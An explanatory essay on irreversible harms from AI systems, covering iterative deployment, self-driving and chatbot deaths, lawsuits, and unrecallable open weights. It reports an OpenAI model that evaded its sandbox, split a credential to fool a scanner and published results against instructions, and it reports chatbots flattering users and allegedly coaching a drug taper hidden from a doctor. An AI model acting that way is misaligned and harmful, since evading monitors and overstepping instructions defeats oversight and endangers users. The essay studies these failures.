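# Irreversible harms from AI systems too weak to cause catastrophe

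## The case for learning from early failures, and what makes a harm irreversible

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps of growing capability, so that developers and society can learn from failures in use how to make the next system safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defended the practice in several public statements. Present systems are weak compared with the ones developers expect to build later, so their mistakes should be small, and people can learn from them with little harm done.

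How bad an early failure is depends on how long its harm lasts as well as how large it is. Some early failures cause harm that ends once the developer corrects the system. Others cause permanent losses, as when a person dies or strangers obtain copies of a private file. Such losses are usually *sub-catastrophic*, meaning too small to end civilisation or cripple it permanently, however grave for those who suffer them. The term limits how large a harm can be, but not how long it can last. Anyone who defends learning from early failures has to account for both the size and the duration of the harm.

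### Why developers release weak systems early

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, one of the earlier statements of this case, sets out OpenAI's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying less powerful versions first. It argued that this would give policymakers time to write rules and let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

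Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same phrase on stage in April 2025, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power* (2025). Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, had suggested to him that a good safety record is beside the point when the technology's power grows exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes rise as that power grows, but said developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them and collecting feedback early in that growth.

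OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives the fullest version of this argument. It contrasts two pictures of progress. In a discontinuous world, AI jumps at one moment from solving toy problems to changing everything, and developers can only rehearse for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI explained its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, in this way. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believes in the continuous world, where "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

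Set out as steps, the reasoning runs roughly like this (the numbering is not OpenAI's):

1. Capability grows gradually, so what people learn from one system applies to the next.
2. Use in the world reveals dangers that laboratory tests miss.
3. The failures of weak systems do limited damage.
4. Developers and society correct what the failures reveal.
5. So releasing weak systems early makes the later, stronger ones safer.

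OpenAI's argument defends releasing systems only while failures stay small. If the risks of a future model outweigh its benefits, the company expects to test it in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has helped to develop. It also says that anyone planning to share a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let their holder run and alter it) should first consider how a malicious party could modify it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls it obvious that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

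OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example. The company had built a model that could work on one problem by itself for very long periods, and it let staff use the model in a limited, monitored way. The model then did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models gave up when they reached the edge of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer confines a model, but this one often kept trying to get around the restriction. It once split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it, then rejoined the pieces when it needed them.

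OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it reported no serious circumvention.

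All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and several weeks is a short time. Still, the episode supports the second step, since monitored use revealed behaviour that the old tests had missed. It supports releasing models to the public less strongly, because the people exposed to the failures were mostly the developer's own employees, and the developer could stop everything at once.

### Who has to prove what

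Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the March 2025 statement almost as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of it but disputed the passage on GPT-2. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, said it was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He also said nobody had based the caution over GPT-2 on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

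He worried more about the rule the retelling seemed to set. Concerns would count as alarmist, and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Without that evidence, the company would keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

A burden of proof decides which side loses when evidence is missing. With a new AI system, evidence is nearly always missing because, as the second step of OpenAI's own argument holds, use reveals dangers that tests do not. If the burden falls on those who urge caution, they can hardly ever win before release, because the proof they need comes from the release. Society may be able to live with this when a harm stops once the developer fixes the system, but when the harm is permanent, the proof comes too late to prevent it.

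It would be unfair to say that OpenAI adopted such a rule, because the same statement also discusses acting before risks fully materialise, and Brundage said only that it "feels as if" the burden had moved. His objection is about which way a company will lean when it is unsure, and one blog post can't settle that. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted iterative deployment for present systems, with proper precautions, but drew a different lesson from GPT-2. He conceded that the fears about the model look silly in hindsight, but said the gradual release was meant to test them while OpenAI could still turn the model off. He thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

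The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and said the time for trial and error was over. He had helped draft the company's framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported his call for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

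### What a correction does not reach

Mowshowitz sensibly wants an off switch, and OpenAI had one in 2026, but an incident in OpenAI's July post shows how much such a switch may be unable to undo. The long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way of lowering the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step. It was told to post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published them on the contest's public page.

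OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries credit it as a source. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's AI model, which got the method from the public page while another firm was testing the model.

Nobody was hurt, and the contestants were probably glad to have the method. But OpenAI did everything a developer should do according to the argument for iterative deployment. It noticed the problem, paused, repaired the model and tightened the safeguards, yet none of those steps could remove the method from other people's work. A developer can correct what a system will do next, but it may have no means of undoing what has already happened to people and things outside the company.

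An *irreversible harm* is a loss that remains after someone has corrected or withdrawn the system that caused it. The part of a harm that remains after the fix is the *residual harm*. When a chatbot leaks a customer's address, fixing it prevents further leaks, but strangers still have the copies they already obtained. The residual harm can be nearly all of the harm or almost none of it, however good the fix is.

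Permanence counts in OpenAI's measures of risk only when the harm is very large. The March 2025 statement ranks failures from harm to one person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to the worst outcomes, and it uses the word "irrecoverable" only for the last. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability gets the closest tracking if it meets five criteria, including that the harm is severe and that it is "instantaneous or irremediable". A permanent harm to fifty people fails the severity criterion, so its permanence makes no difference. OpenAI notes that other safeguards cover many harms below this threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention.

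In the framework, OpenAI also accepts that for new severe risks, developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. It relies on learning from failure only for less severe harms, and that argument depends on the stakes being low. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide on the day of Altman's TED talk, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In September 2025 Raine quoted Altman's remark to a US Senate subcommittee and asked, "low stakes for who?" His testimony, Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, ends by describing the family's loss as irreversible.

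### When a loss counts as irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) with the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so irreversibility in this sense doesn't help in choosing between policies.

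Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible damage to nature have one of two things in mind, the first of which is lost flexibility. Suppose a government must decide whether to let loggers clear an ancient redwood forest, and does not yet know what the forest is worth. If it waits, it can still permit logging once it knows more, but it can't restore the forest after it has been cleared. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth paying for, and economists call a version of this value quasi-option value.

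The other kind of irreversibility is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species mean not only that the loss was large but that nothing else, including money, can replace the species. Sunstein adds that this does not make the species infinitely valuable. People often make trade-offs between unique and ordinary things, and even parents take only some of the possible precautions for their children.

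Both ideas apply to AI. A company that publishes a model's weights loses flexibility, because it can no longer withdraw the model, whatever it later learns about the model's dangers. A death is the loss of someone unique. Neither idea covers the tennis afternoon. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds a useful test, under which a loss is irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what people can do is not enough. Once a developer has fixed an AI system, we can ask what it would take to put the affected people back where they were, and whether anyone can do it. If a chatbot goes offline for an afternoon, its users lose the afternoon but lose nothing more once the service returns, so by this test the outage is a reversible harm.

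The test deliberately leaves out how bad the harm is. Losing a wisdom tooth, another of Sunstein's examples, is irreversible but too minor to need a special policy. If polluted air puts 200 people in hospital and all of them recover fully, the harm is reversible but far more serious. The same pollution would be much worse if it killed those 200 people, which is why Sunstein sometimes treats irreversibility as a kind of amplifier. But irreversibility adds little to a trivial harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate principles of precaution for irreversible harms and for catastrophic ones.

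He also warns that any choice can cause irreversible losses, which counts in OpenAI's favour. If a useful medical tool is released two years late, patients it would have saved in that time will have died. Showing that a release could do permanent harm is therefore a reason to examine both releasing and delaying more carefully, but does not by itself settle which to choose.

### Three grades of irreversibility

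Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates reversible harms from irreversible ones. He suspects that they lie on a continuum and that the question is how much reversal would cost. For AI, it helps to group harms by what makes them hard to undo.

Some losses cannot be reversed. Adam Raine's death, which his family blames on ChatGPT, is one of them, and no later version of the chatbot can undo it.

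Other losses *cannot be recalled*. Copies exist where the developer cannot reach them, even though nothing has been destroyed, as with the training method that OpenAI's model posted to the public contest. Recall fails because there may be many holders and the company doesn't know who they all are. It would have to find each one, persuade or compel them to delete their copies, and check that they had. Unlike a death, this kind of harm can also grow after the fix, because each holder can make more copies.

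The remaining grade is *costly to reverse*. The harm can be undone, but undoing it gets harder with time because people build on what is already there. Mowshowitz points to a likely example in the AI industry, where a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready would shape every company's decisions, including those of companies that would rather wait. This grade is the hardest to recognise early, when acting would be easiest, because at that stage it looks as if anyone could reverse the harm at any time.

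American environmental law has met the same difficulty. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they commit to it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that an agency does harm by skipping the study, even before any damage to the land, because officials seldom tear down what they have built. Sunstein reads the judgment partly as a defence of flexibility, since a court that halts the work early keeps the choice open.

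## Deaths attributed to AI systems and the fixes that followed

What developers learn from a death can protect only other people. How many it protects depends on whether anyone establishes what went wrong and whether the fix reaches other products that could fail in the same way. The best-documented cases involve driving systems, because official investigators could use the cars' own records.

### Cars that drive themselves

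On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the seconds before the collision.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second pause before any hard braking so that false alarms would not jolt the car. Uber had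 also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's maker, because the two systems might interfere with each other. The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and criticised both Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

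Uber stopped testing, removed the pause, let Volvo's braking run alongside its own, and returned to public roads nine months later. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which recognised Herzberg in time to start braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Developers can rarely test a fix so directly. Other companies didn't have Uber's software, though, and could learn only from the NTSB's account. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, began requiring all companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

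Tesla's Autopilot took much longer to correct. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The first known U.S. death of a driver using it was in May 2016. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 and examined 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient or something else explained the crash. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

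In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more warnings to keep drivers attentive. By April 2024 Tesla had reported 20 crashes in cars with the update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, noting that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that part. The inquiry was still open at the end of 2025. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides, a bystander hit by a car on Autopilot in 2019, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. In January 2026 Tesla dropped Autopilot from new cars in the United States and steered buyers towards its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA was investigating separately.

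Herzberg's death led to a quick repair that a single company could test. The Autopilot remedy took more than seven years, and the regulator could not say whether it worked.

### What families allege about chatbots

No public body investigates chatbot-linked deaths the way the NTSB investigated Herzberg's. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, so it is one side's account.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. He died less than a year after he began using the app, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. His mother claims that he became addicted to it and that his mental health collapsed. Character.AI argued that American free speech law bars the claim, as it had barred suits over music, films and video games. The company also argued that product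 liability law does not cover services, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and said she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether she also treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The case settled in January 2026, before any court had ruled on whether the app caused the death.

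Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died. They allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made him dependent on it, gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The number flagged each week rose from two or three in December to over 20 by April. If those figures are right, OpenAI had warning that he was in danger before he died and did too little about it.

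OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Its court filing attributes the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT (quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he tried to get around its safeguards, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years. These claims and his parents' account could all be true. Shortly after the suit, OpenAI conceded in a statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations (The Shortcut, *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*). No court has ruled on the merits.

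In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, believing that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Both estates are suing OpenAI, hers in a California state court and his in a federal one, and both claim that ChatGPT confirmed and expanded his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model led to her killing and whether it led to his suicide are separate questions, and he decided neither. In cases like this one, the person killed may never have used the system or had a chance to accept its risks.

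Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents say that for nearly three years he had used ChatGPT mainly for homework and hobbies, until he asked it about Stoic philosophy in January. They allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and a romantic view of death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's timeline, in which he asked the chatbot about ending his life on 30 March and died 23 days later without anyone having alerted his parents. The family says that Lebanese police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and listed the conversations as a contributing factor. No court has tested these claims. In the wider litigation, OpenAI mainly argues, as Character.AI did, that its chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law.

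A California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI early in 2026, and by 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The number of suits overstates the number of deaths, because some plaintiffs are alive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned deaths. The count also excludes suits in other courts, such as the federal one for Soelberg, and nine brought by states. Florida sued in June and eight other states followed in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safer than they were.

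Nobody keeps an official count of these deaths. Courts, police and the press connected roughly 40 deaths with chatbots from 2023 to late 2026. In a little under half of them, a chatbot's user killed or allegedly killed someone else. In some cases a chatbot allegedly encouraged a suicide over months, and in others police found only that a suspect had typed questions into one. The deadliest event was the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, which killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before, and its managers had decided against telling the police. The company changed its rules on contacting police after the shooting.

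### Bowen Wan and the retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, appears in many of these suits, and OpenAI tried several times to correct or withdraw it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said, and reversed it within days. The company explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others in the industry also train models for approval in this way. Some testers had felt that the updated model was slightly off, but trials with users looked good and OpenAI went ahead.

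Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it played no part in his death. When OpenAI reversed the update, it kept GPT-4o in service and, as far as is publicly known, restored essentially the version he had been using.

On 7 August 2025, two days after Soelberg killed his mother, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. OpenAI claimed that the new model made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and users' emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

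Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, used it after that. She had had epilepsy since she was 14. She had consulted ChatGPT since 2023 about relationships and insurance, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week, according to her parents' lawsuit. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job. She worried that lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, was slowing her speech and would hurt her in interviews.

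Her parents allege that on 16 January 2026 GPT-4o produced a day-by-day plan that took her from her full dose to none in about 25 days. They say that before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, it advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that could have shown her falling drug level, and the chatbot praised her for it. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

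As the dose fell, Wan described confusion and lost time, symptoms like those of her earlier seizures. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* reports that the chatbot told her she was "absolutely not to worry". She took her last dose around 10 February. On 11 February she asked about a headache, and the chatbot replied that it was not dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery.

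She died on or about 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app. Acquaintances found her body on 14 February, after her parents in China could not reach her. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, and the company had not yet answered in court by late October.

OpenAI told reporters that Wan's case was heartbreaking and that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the company gave much the same reply to the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025 after asking the chatbot about drugs. The reply is accurate and matters to people who use ChatGPT now, but it does nothing for Wan or Nelson. In Wan's case, it also omits that OpenAI had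 withdrawn the model five months before she asked for the plan and then brought it back.

If OpenAI had not reversed its August withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model could not have written her schedule. Another model might have written something similar, but nobody has published a test of that. OpenAI also had reasons to restore GPT-4o, since some customers relied on it and removing a product without warning also harms people. But those customers had built habits around the model, which made a technically simple withdrawal harder to sustain than it would have been a year earlier. If her parents are right, reversing it may have led to her death.

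Her parents' lawyers also argue that a better safeguard was already available. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, prohibits models from reproducing copyrighted text and doesn't let users override that rule, but it gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the complaint: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

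The comparison shows that OpenAI could make firm rules, but a ban on discussing medicines would also have drawbacks. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and some of them have no doctor to ask. A narrower rule against writing plans to stop a prescribed drug without a doctor's knowledge would have covered Wan's case and restricted other users much less.

### How quickly the fixes came, and how far they spread

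The delays below run from the death to the fix, and for Autopilot from the first known American death of a driver using it.

| Death | Main fix | Delay | Did it reach other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine Herzberg, March 2018 | Uber removed the braking pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on | 9 months | The software did not; a duty to report crashes covered all companies from June 2021 |
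| Drivers and others in Autopilot crashes, from May 2016 | Tesla's recall added warnings for inattentive drivers | 7½ years | No |
| Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | Character.AI added crisis messages, then ended open-ended chat for under-18s | 8 months; 21 months | No general ban followed; ChatGPT still allowed such chat for teenagers |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5, then added parental controls | 4 months; 5 months | Partly; Meta announced controls for its own chatbot characters in October 2025 |
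| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg, August 2025 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it, then retired it | 2 days, reversed; 6 months | No |
| Bowen Wan, February 2026 | GPT-4o left the consumer app | 1 day | No; outside developers could still use the model when it left the app |
| Mathias Habib, April 2026 | None that OpenAI has publicly tied to his death | – | – |

A fix can come soon after a death even if no one learned from that death. OpenAI had scheduled the retirement of GPT-4o before Wan died, and the launch of GPT-5 was not a response to the deaths in Greenwich.

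Character.AI made the most drastic change of any chatbot company. From November 2025 it stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, instead of trying to make each reply safer. Five months later Habib, who was 15, was still holding open-ended conversations about death with ChatGPT. OpenAI had introduced its own safeguards by then, including alerts that tell parents when a child discusses self-harm. The alerts work only if a parent has linked an account to the child's, and Habib's father says the family had never worried about ChatGPT. The alleged warning sign on 30 March came six weeks after GPT-4o had left the app, so if his parents are right, retiring that model did not remove the danger.

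Other chatbot makers did not adopt the rule Character.AI introduced in response to a death, although they could have copied it without its code. They had commercial reasons not to, and could fairly argue that a general assistant used for schoolwork differs from an app built for role-play. But the argument for iterative deployment depends on companies adopting each other's lessons, because a teenager who leaves one chatbot can open another in a minute.

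### Why cause is hard to establish

Investigators of Herzberg's death knew what the software had registered at each moment, and Uber could test different software on the same scene. When a death follows months of conversation with a chatbot, nobody can repeat those months with a different chatbot to find out whether the person would have lived.

People who die after using chatbots often had other troubles. Soelberg had struggled with alcohol and gone through a divorce. Wan had epilepsy, which can kill without warning. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy kills about one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year, and more of those with severe seizures. At the average rate, the chance of such a death in any given 25 days is about one in 15,000. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation of Wan's death, even if her own risk was several times the average. A test after her death found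 the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level in the usual range, which strengthens the connection.

The chatbot's more serious fault was helping her stop lamotrigine, a drug that worked, without her doctors knowing. Her neurologist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered it, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. The speed of the plan was less of a problem. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that the official American label calls for reducing the drug over at least two weeks, and her plan took longer.

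The problem is larger with suicide, because many people talk to chatbots and many people die by suicide. OpenAI's 2025 data show that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them, and some would leave long conversations about suicide. Finding such a conversation is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death. The contents may be stronger evidence, especially if the replies supplied information or discouraged the person from getting help.

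The same arithmetic should worry OpenAI's defenders. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by one per cent, that would mean about 800 more or fewer deaths a year. The lawsuits concern a few dozen deaths, and most of any additional deaths would never reach court. We can't tell from the lawsuits how large the harm is, or even whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

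To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a given model. One person's history can sometimes serve as a crude substitute. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*, Nelson's family alleges that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about drugs until GPT-4o was released, and answered them afterwards. This suggests that the model's design made the difference, but Nelson was also older by then and may have been asking differently.

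The full conversations are often unavailable. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, partly to protect the family's privacy, so outsiders can't weigh the 377 flagged messages against the 100 referrals to help. Lawyers for Adams's estate say OpenAI refused to give them her son's full chat history. Habib's parents waited three months for information while the police examined his devices. Even when families can read chats on a phone, they depend on the company to tell them which warnings its systems raised and who saw them.

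In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, 60 written clinical scenarios to test whether it would send people to emergency care when they needed it. It recommended something less urgent in more than half of the true emergencies. Because the cases were written scenarios, the result shows a weakness in the advice but doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. Ramaswamy told Fox News, in *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*, that no independent body evaluates such products before they reach the public.

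In October 2025 OpenAI said that clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about self-harm had found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is some evidence that the fix works, but it comes from the company's own tests, and the number of bad replies may not track the number of deaths.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help people. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of their chatbot Therabot with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. Therabot was built to deliver therapy and staff monitored its messages, so the result does not carry over to ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford had earlier surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.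 The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can check what those 30 would have done without Replika. Claims that a chatbot caused a death have the same weakness, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

Cars again allow a better comparison, because researchers can count crashes per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. Its own staff did the analysis, but outsiders can check part of it using the crash reports that all companies must now file. If the figure is roughly right, years of cautious deployment have already prevented serious injuries that would have happened if the developer had waited for certainty.

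OpenAI could compare chatbot models across hundreds of millions of users, as it already does when it tests which replies people prefer. But it isn't told when a user dies. It learns of the death if the family finds the conversation on the user's phone and calls a lawyer, so the most serious failures are the least likely to reach the people who could learn from them.

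## Model weights that cannot be recalled

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users could not keep the model, because it ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and they had only received its replies. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because everyone who downloads them has the whole model.

The weights are an ordinary file. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, takes up about 3.6 gigabytes in the version described in Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, so it would fit on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the file and free software can run the model at home without an internet connection. The model sends no data to its maker, so the maker can't switch it off, force an update or see what people do with it. A hosting site can count downloads, but not the copies that people pass on.

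People who have the file can also change it by training it further. They do this to adapt models to a new language, a drawing style or a company's documents, and each altered version can be copied too. If the original memorised private information, the altered versions may still contain it.

Further training can also remove safeguards. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says someone with the weights can often reverse this easily. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards as weaknesses appear, or withdraw the model.

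### Release, leak and theft

Weights can get out by open release, when the developer publishes them, by a leak, when someone with permission to use them passes them on, or by theft. (People can also reproduce much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, without ever having the weights.)

The best-known leak came in March 2023. Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to share it. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent legal notices to some of the sites that helped people download them, but it had no way to reach people who already had them. Within days, a programmer had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so it evidently didn't consider the leak a disaster.

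Theft is harder to observe. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold access to an image generator, and the company's models were soon circulating online. Those thieves made the theft public, but a government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to hide it, and the developer might never find out.

How a model's weights get out hardly matters once many people have them, but it matters a good deal before that, because a developer that plans to publish can choose which model to release, test how it behaves without its safeguards, and leave dangerous material out of its training. Someone who leaks or steals a model may take one that its developer had decided was too dangerous to publish.

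### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and images of child abuse

After a release goes wrong, the developer can improve its next model, take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to remove other copies. The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows the limits of these steps.

The model turns written descriptions into pictures. Runway, an American company, published this version in October 2022. Its developers had trained it on part of LAION-5B, an index of links to more than five billion online images with their captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that some of those links led to sexual images of children.

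The researchers did this without looking at the images. They mainly used software that turns each picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The team, led by David Thiel, also searched for pictures similar to the known ones and had outside organisations check the new candidates (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 3,226 suspected images, and outside checks confirmed about a third.

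That is fewer than one image in a million, though fingerprint matching mostly finds images that somebody has already reported. Nobody knows how much these images contributed to the model's abilities. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had assumed image generators produced such material by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. A model can still do that even if its makers remove every illegal image from the training data. People can also train it further to produce such material, a risk that the child safety charity Thorn describes in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*.

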